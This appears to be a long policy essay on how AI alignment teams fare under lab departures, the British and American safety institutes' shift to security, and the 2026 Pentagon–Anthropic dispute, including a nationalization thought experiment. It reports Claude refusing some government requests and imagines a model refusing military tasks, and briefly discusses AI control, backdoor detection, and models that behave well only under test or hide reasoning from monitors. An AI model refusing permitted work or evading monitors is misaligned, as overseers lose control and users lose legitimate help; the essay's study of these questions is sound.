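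*OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024 and Leike followed within hours. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was building than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That choice is defensible, since researchers learn a lot from real models, but it replaced the agenda the team had existed to pursue.

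More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for systems that can do most economically valuable work. He said about 16 remained and described the departures as people "individually giving up". He was a critic of the company, and his count covered more than the Superalignment team. He also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. But he thought publishing had become harder because the communications and lobbying staff had more say over what researchers could release about the risks of AGI. OpenAI's exit agreements also let the company take back vested shares from former employees who criticized it, until Altman promised in May 2024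 to change the terms. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

### OpenAI's reorganizations of 2026

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because it was probably not an alignment research group. OpenAI created it in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam and described it as a support function that explained the company's mission. In February 2026 the company disbanded the team and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reports that a spokesperson said they were doing similar work in other roles but did not disclose the roles. Achiam became "chief futurist" and left the company in July.

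The changes that summer affected research more directly. In July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new job covered both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. The argument is good as far as access goes, since a safety team that works alongside the people training a model can get to it before training ends. But an executive responsible for both development and safety has to trade one against the other, and nobody outside the executive's office sees the trade. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the same risk with Milton Shaw. Unlike Shaw, Glaese came from safety work, so her case may turn out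 differently.

In August OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and passed its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. The company had already replaced the team's head once and spread some of its work among several teams, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

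Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that managers accused him of dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels" (the article also appears in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). All three had warned colleagues about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control. Current reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and researchers can check those steps for signs of bad behaviour. A design that did more of its reasoning in internal numbers would take away that evidence.

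The researchers thought the firings had made others afraid to speak up. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's reply that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and that its investigation had found a breach beyond what their letter described. OpenAI has not published the evidence, and the researchers say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, a private lab had decided which outsiders its alignment researchers could talk to, and about what. OpenAI did let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, assess its safety systems from inside, but METR said the company redacted some of the findings it could share.

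David Robinson, who had worked on OpenAI's reports on its safety testing, resigned soon afterwards. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* summarizes his essay for The Atlantic, in which he gave as his reasons the company's culture and a need for new science before anyone builds much more capable systems. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists ten other senior people who left in 2026, most of them from commercial or product jobs. Because such lists leave out hiring, they can't show whether OpenAI had more or fewer safety staff at the end of the year than at the start.

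### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

A government that merged several labs would have to decide which alignment staff to keep and who would lead them. Google faced a small version of this problem in April 2023, when it combined its two main AI labs, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, into Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, led the combined lab.

DeepMind's alignment group survived the merger and grew while OpenAI's equivalent was losing people. In August 2024 the DeepMind group's leaders wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, that the group had grown by 39 percent the year before and by 37 percent so far that year. They did not give the headcount, so the group may still have been small.

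Keeping an alignment team was easier in Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind than it would be in a government merger. Google already owned both laboratories, so nobody needed a security clearance to keep a job, and no new owner arrived with different aims. DeepMind had the stronger tradition of work on long-term risk, and its chief executive took charge. If Brain's managers had run the merged lab, the alignment group might have had to argue for its existence. A project that combined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have to choose among three alignment teams with different methods, and a government official might make that choice. Google's researchers could also have left for OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both hiring throughout the merger.

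### Where departing researchers went

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues, several of whom had worked on safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021 and could keep studying the most capable models because they raised money and trained their own.

Others later followed them to Anthropic. Leike joined in 2024 and continued to lead alignment research, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved there that August. Andrea Vallone, who had worked on how ChatGPT should respond to people in emotional distress, left OpenAI in late 2025 and joined Leike's team (莊, *OpenAI再失一名元老*). Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (Fortune, 2024), and Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as head of safety systems, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Each researcher gave up a team, a codebase and access to OpenAI's newest model, but could hope to work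 on similar models elsewhere.

Moving to a rival lab does not help a researcher who objects to all of them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. According to Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and concluded that neither was acting responsibly. Others have left the industry for policy work or non-profits. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) reports that Achiam said on leaving that he thought it possible to work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab. He is probably right about writing policy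 and designing audits, but outsiders can run experiments on the newest models only with the lab's permission.

Movement between labs can also harm the lab that loses people. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when an organization gets worse, the members who care most about quality often leave first, and the organization loses its most demanding critics. This fits what happened at OpenAI in 2024, when the researchers most worried about its direction went elsewhere, which helped Anthropic and left fewer people inside OpenAI to object. A supporter of a single national project could argue that it would keep worried researchers in the one place where their objections mattered, but that would be an advantage only if someone there had to listen to them.

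### Threatening to leave together

The ability to leave also helps people who stay, because employers know about it. The clearest case is the revolt that brought Altman back in November 2023. The board fired him on a Friday, and by Monday employees were circulating a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. About 500 people signed at first (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97 percent (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

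The employees' threat to leave worked partly because Microsoft was ready to hire all of them. Their shares would also have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed, so most of them had a financial reason to sign as well as loyalty. They were defending a chief executive rather than safety research, and the board they opposed included three directors focused on AGI safety, all of whom lost their seats. The letter is good evidence that a lab's workforce can act together within a day, but poor evidence that it would do so for an alignment team.

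A 2026 petition gives some idea of how many would resign. Wang and 1,385 others asked the American government to pace AI development, and she guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her estimate in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The estimate is hers alone, and signing a petition is much easier than resigning.

A small group might be enough if its members were hard to replace. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from November 2026, claims that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out. The post also proposes that staff organize across rival labs. If OpenAI's managers said they had to adopt a dangerous design before Anthropic did, the company's researchers could ask friends at Anthropic whether they would also refuse to build it. Wiblin, in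 *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, adds that labs fear losing both staff and recruits if employees conclude that they are working for the bad guys.

### What a single project would take away

A single national project would weaken this kind of pressure, because researchers who resigned would have no rival domestic lab to join. They also could not found a new lab, as Amodei's group did, if the project controlled the necessary chips or the law reserved large training runs for the state. Managers would therefore have less reason to worry about resignations when deciding whether to give the alignment team its computing power. Federal law would also bar the staff from striking if they became federal employees, though employees of a private contractor would keep that right.

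One main reply is that a national project would have no domestic competitor, so its managers could not reject a safety team's advice by citing the threat of one, as an OpenAI manager can today by pointing to Anthropic. That is a real gain, but the managers could point to China instead. The other is that researchers could move to a lab abroad. Some could, but American export controls can apply to what a researcher knows as well as to chips, and a government that had nationalized AI for security reasons would have a strong incentive to enforce them.

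Whether alignment researchers can move to another lab therefore depends largely on the form of the takeover. If the government directs one lab and leaves its rivals alone, researchers who object can move to a rival, as they do now. If it imposes the same rule on every lab, such as a compulsory security clearance, a researcher who fails the clearance cannot work at any of them, even though the labs may still compete.

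## The British and American AI safety institutes after their turn to security

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and steered them towards national security. Neither institute trains frontier models, so its staff never had the access to one that a lab's alignment team has. But their experience is direct evidence of what happens to safety researchers when the government employing them changes its priorities, as it might after taking over a lab.

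### What the institutes did before 2025

The British institute's founding paper listed four subjects for its tests: dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons, effects on society such as bias, the security of AI systems, and loss of control, meaning that people might no longer be able to restrain a capable system acting on its own.

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a reference page, reports that it had an initial budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 members, including major labs. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the British institute. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI,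 became its head of AI safety.

In its 2024 strategy, the American institute promised to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and coordinate with similar bodies. The later turn to security was less abrupt than the change of name suggests, because national security was already a large part of the institute's work. NIST hired Christiano mainly to test models for capabilities that worried national security officials, and in November 2024 the institute formed a testing taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments.

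### Britain's new name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department, DSIT (2025), called this a "reset" in its press release and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). The institute gained a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and closer ties with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

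Kyle also claimed that the institute's work "won't change" (TechRadar, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*). This was plainly untrue of its work on bias, but harder to judge for loss of control. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) explained the new name only with examples of people misusing AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But a written statement to the Commons, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces under the same date, warns that risks may also come "from the models themselves" and calls the institute critical to dealing with them.

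The research agenda that the institute published that May still included loss of control. It covered cyber, chemical and criminal misuse, as well as autonomous systems, alignment, and "control", or preventing a model from doing harm even if its alignment has failed. In its plan, the alignment team described its subject as systems that pursue harmful courses of action outside human control. The AI Security Institute also kept some of its research on society. Its website still features a large study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people, a subject close to the misinformation in its original remit.

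In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the new defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI, despite the models' security weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, because a body that helps the armed forces adopt a model has a reason to judge it good enough. Nothing the UK institute has published since shows this happening, though its defence work is the part outsiders are least likely to see.

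### The Alignment Project

Less than six months after the renaming, the institute announced that it would pay researchers outside government to work on alignment. *Announcing the Alignment Project* (AI Security Institute, 30 July 2025) describes a global fund of over £15 million. The first partners, listed in *The Alignment Project* on the government's grants website, included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

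OpenAI and Microsoft pledged money to the fund in February 2026. According to GovConExec, it then stood at more than $36.3 million and had made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives the total as over £27 million, which is roughly £450,000 a project. The Canadian research organization CIFAR, a partner, contributed $1 million and supported four Canadian projects with up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

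Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and can include cloud computing and credits for commercial models. The institute also offers its own alignment researchers as advisers. A university group can therefore run experiments it could not otherwise afford. Only the labs can change how a frontier model is trained, so the grants supplement the labs' alignment teams but could not replace them. The grants also support researchers whose jobs would not depend on who owned the labs.

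The fund's growth is limited evidence of state commitment, partly because companies and charities contributed some of the money. Two of the contributors, OpenAI and Anthropic, build the systems the research is meant to make safe. The government had also expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but the institute has since closed applications and considers a similar programme unlikely that year. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

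### British money and leadership in 2026

In October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies the wider package by citing "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats" and gives £165 million to a separate biosecurity initiative, more than the institute was promised. Ministers were presenting AI safety to taxpayers mostly as protection against attackers. The institute's managers will decide how much of the £120 million goes to the alignment team.

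The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it advertises priority access to leading models. Its leadership has moved closer to the rest of government. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she became vice-chair and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

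These connections gave the institute a way to raise loss of control with ministers. At the end of November, its two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

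Burnham asked them to publish the letter. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The first of his four proposed guardrails, that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in, is close to a definition of alignment research. The British institute began under a Conservative government, changed its name under Labour's Keir Starmer and kept its work on loss of control under Burnham.

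The British institute still has no power to stop a release. It is not a regulator, and labs let it test their models voluntarily. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. If it criticized labs harshly in public, it could lose the access its testing depends on.

### The American renaming

The American institute came closer to disappearing. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month reporters learned that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 recently hired employees, who had little legal protection. The institute was barely a year old, so many of its staff were recent hires. NIST ended up making smaller cuts, and the institute survived.

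The American institute's agenda was already changing. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had revised the agreement for the institute's research partners, dropping "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and requesting work on reducing "ideological bias".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 3 June. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He also promised the Center would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards. It would write voluntary standards, test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and look for "backdoors" and covert malicious behaviour in foreign systems. It would also become industry's main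 point of contact in the government, according to NIST's (2025) slides announcing the change.

Some of the work on that list overlaps with alignment research. The methods for finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, resemble those for finding a model that behaves well only under test. But the Center was to look for backdoors mainly in other countries' models, where the concern is sabotage by a hostile government rather than an accident in training. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and named the Center as a partner in a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control.

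Neither subject is among the five priorities in slides that NIST (2026) presented the following March. The priorities were spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The programme may have continued under one of those headings, but a researcher who wanted to study deception in American models would have had to justify the work as secure deployment.

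### Three directors in four months

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the Center in April 2026, but he was out within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still joining, and thanked him for his willingness to serve. According to the Washington Post, as summarized in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute at the time. Burns had the background that the British institute advertises in its senior staff.

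Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls his departure abrupt. The Commerce Department gave no reason for it, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, an engineer sworn in as NIST's director on 30 June, became acting head of the Center in July while remaining NIST's director, according to ANSI (2026). The Center still had no permanent director in November.

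By then the Center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed a presidential order in late September that directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains.

Many of its researchers kept working through these changes. According to Transformer's two sources, the Center went on testing frontier models as it had under Biden, and Christiano was still its head of AI safety in mid-2026. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. However, the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also reports departures, without giving a number. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser,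 told a House hearing that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in private companies (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Burns's removal may have put off other lab employees who were considering a period in government.

### Fewer reports and little money

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a web page describing its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the Center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Congress began asking about the missing assessments in August. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the Center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The officials asked for anonymity to protect people still working there.

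Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury the Center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. Both are possible, but the White House has already shown that it can stop the reports. Since June, outside researchers have lost most of their ability to check the Center's methods and learn from its results.

Its researchers have also had little influence on decisions. According to Transformer, their tests had little effect on the government's June order restricting Anthropic's models. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their leading models that summer list vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the Center. The Center might have reported some privately, so the comparison is better evidence of whose work is public than of the gap in ability, which it may overstate.

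The Center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raises that to about $15 million for 2026. The British institute's budget is about eight times the $10 million figure, according to the Associated Press, or almost six times the $15 million figure, according to Transformer. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would establish the Center permanently in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the Center needs closer to $100 million. Other proposals would give the Center a role in mandatory testing.

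### Security as a rival and as a source of money

Security work could displace alignment research because each new partner takes some of a small staff's time. Security agencies look for enemies, and a model that deceives its own developers may have no enemy behind it, so defence and police partners will tend to ask for help with other problems. Their questions also produce clearer results. A researcher can show a minister that a model helped a novice with a step towards a weapon, but a model's hidden aims may not show up in any test.

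Governments fund security more readily than research with no obvious beneficiary, and security funding is easier to defend after a change of government. By 2025, officials in Washington associated the word "safety" with censorship. A name without that association might have let the same people keep working on the same models.

Britain's record mostly supports the argument that security protects safety research. The institute dropped its work on bias but kept its work on loss of control, and it created its alignment fund after the change of name. The evidence doesn't show that the new name brought in the money. AFP links the October funding package to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents, and a body still called the Safety Institute might have received as much. But the worry that the security agenda would push out alignment work has not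 come true so far.

In the United States, alignment lost its place on the published agenda, and the new name brought no increase in the annual appropriation. The name may have helped save the office, since the administration kept it while throwing out most of Biden's AI policy. Other priorities besides security also replaced alignment. Two of the five in the 2026 slides are about getting more people to use American AI, and a third is about the race with China. The Center sits in a department whose purpose is economic growth, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department for that reason. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict when it both promoted reactors and judged their safety.

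The two governments also meant different things by security. Within ten days of the renaming, British ministers told Parliament that a model acting without human direction could itself be a threat, so alignment researchers could do their usual work under the new name. Lutnick's definition focused on foreign systems and enemies' misuse of AI, which gave Christiano and his colleagues much less justification for alignment work. That may change, because in October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI's risks. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches.

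## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

While the British and American institutes were changing their priorities, the Pentagon tried to change those of Anthropic, a private lab that had until then been a willing military supplier. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Military staff used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the dispute, most of which neither side contested.

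### The demand and the two limits

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction on the model and accept a clause that let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets with no person involved.

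The two limits rested on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but argued that current models were too unreliable to run them. He wrote that the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability. His objection to surveillance was mostly about law and liberty. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. An alignment team can supply evidence on the reliability of weapons by measuring how often a model goes wrong in unfamiliar situations, but it has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

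The Pentagon saw the dispute as being about who decides how the military fights. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were understandable, but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. No commander could accept that in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. That policy was only a written promise, because Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude and could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

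Hegseth ended the meeting by saying that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that his company endangered national security and the other that its product was essential to it. He refused on 26 February. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the department's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit.

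About an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

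### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and again in her final judgment on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier, so she did not object to the loss of the contract itself.

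The judges in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the second designation while they considered it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that motives were irrelevant under this law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the same result. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the majority's reading of the statute.

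The designation was still in force in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

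The majority's reasoning could matter to alignment teams well beyond this case. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. In one known example, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If that ability counts as a security risk whenever a lab and its customer disagree about a contract, so does part of an alignment team's work. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar facts. The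 government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and she thought the only ground left was the government's distrust of the company.

### Letters, briefs and resignations

In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies' leaders to refuse the same two uses. Several hundred people signed it, most of them at Google. That is a small share of Google's workforce of well over 100,000, but the signatories were asking their employers to turn down the Pentagon just after it had shown how it responded to Anthropic's refusal.

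On 13 March a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and they filed it again on 22 April for the main hearing, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former judges, former service secretaries and Catholic theologians also backed the company. One brief, by a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, supported the Pentagon. The OpenAI employees were in an awkward position because their company had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In an internal memo leaked to The Information, Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater".

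The best-known resignation was that of Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI. She left in March over the company's Pentagon agreement, which she said it had rushed out before defining the safeguards. She worked on hardware, not alignment. The safety staff whose exits from OpenAI made news later in the year left, or lost their jobs, over other matters. An alignment researcher could still have left over the dispute without making the news.

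Anthropic's alignment staff had little reason to resign, since the company had taken the position that most of them presumably held. Amodei told the department that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave, "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Management was acting on the kind of evidence that safety researchers produce, and it gave up a large customer to do so. The dispute shows how a lab's leaders can protect the authority of safety work, but it is much weaker evidence of what staff would do if their leaders gave in or lost.

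### Hallard's thought experiment

The dispute started a wider argument about nationalization. Futurism quotes Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warning that an industry that refused to help the military would bring nationalization on itself. Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, J. Hallard, a former employee of a frontier lab, tried to work out what would happen if the government kept pushing. He set the legal questions aside, assuming that a government that wants something badly enough will find a legal way to get it. He invented the details of the scenario but believes the mechanisms are real.

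Hallard starts with what makes a lab valuable. A government that seizes a steel mill gets the machines and a known recipe, but there is no settled recipe for a frontier model, and much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of a few hundred people who can leave whenever they like. A lab's lead also reinforces itself, because good models attract users, who provide training data and revenue that helps buy chips. Better models also write better code, which speeds up work on the next one. Hallard argues that coercion would reverse this cycle.

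The scenario opens with a contract dispute much like the real one. The government wants the restrictions removed from a model it already has. It uses the Defense Production Act to give its order priority and gets the model on its own terms. Hallard calls this victory "a depreciating asset", because within a few months competitors' models will overtake the one the government obtained. The lab's business continues, while its more ideological employees prepare for the next conflict.

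The government then demands the newest model and also gets that, under a contract without the disputed terms. But the model refuses requests that look like part of an automated chain for choosing and killing targets. It also refuses to sort intercepted messages in English because they might belong to Americans. These refusals come from the model's training, so there is no separate filter that the military could switch off.

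In compelled retraining, the government demands a new version of the model that is equally capable but without the refusals. The lab answers that it has no such product, that nobody fully understands how a model's alignment relates to its abilities, and that the government can't specify in technical terms what it is ordering. After a legal fight, the lab has to comply.

At first, officials can't see the damage. Employees work fewer late nights, write more formally and document their decisions to protect themselves, and retraining the model takes twice as long as normal. Then three or four important people resign within a month. Hallard expects senior alignment researchers to leave first. The lab then has to reorganize its research teams, and new people have to learn fragile systems that only their predecessors understood. Alignment and safety work slows down, along with everything else that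 happens after a model's first stage of training.

In Hallard's scenario, the lab next has trouble with investors. Hallard assumed that frontier labs were valued at about 25 times their revenue while still losing money, and that they had committed to buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, expecting to raise more money. A public fight with the president and a string of famous resignations lower the lab's valuation and make it harder to raise that money. The government can't let the lab fail, because too much of the economy depends on its contracts, so it guarantees the lab's loans in return for board seats, regular reports and more classified work. That work requires security clearances, which divide the staff. Employees who joined for the money leave too, customers gradually leave, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

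### Where events departed from the scenario

The first two steps happened in part, but with much less force than Hallard imagined. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. The government did not have to carry out the threat, because Amodei had already offered to help the military move to another supplier. According to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed.

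The government also did not have to demand Anthropic's next model, Mythos. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, briefed officials on its ability to find security flaws in software, and gave agencies access. The National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using it that month. Lin said nobody had explained why the government would work so closely with a company it believed to be a saboteur. Relations remained unsettled, and a separate order over foreign access followed in June, but with Mythos both sides had an interest in defending software.

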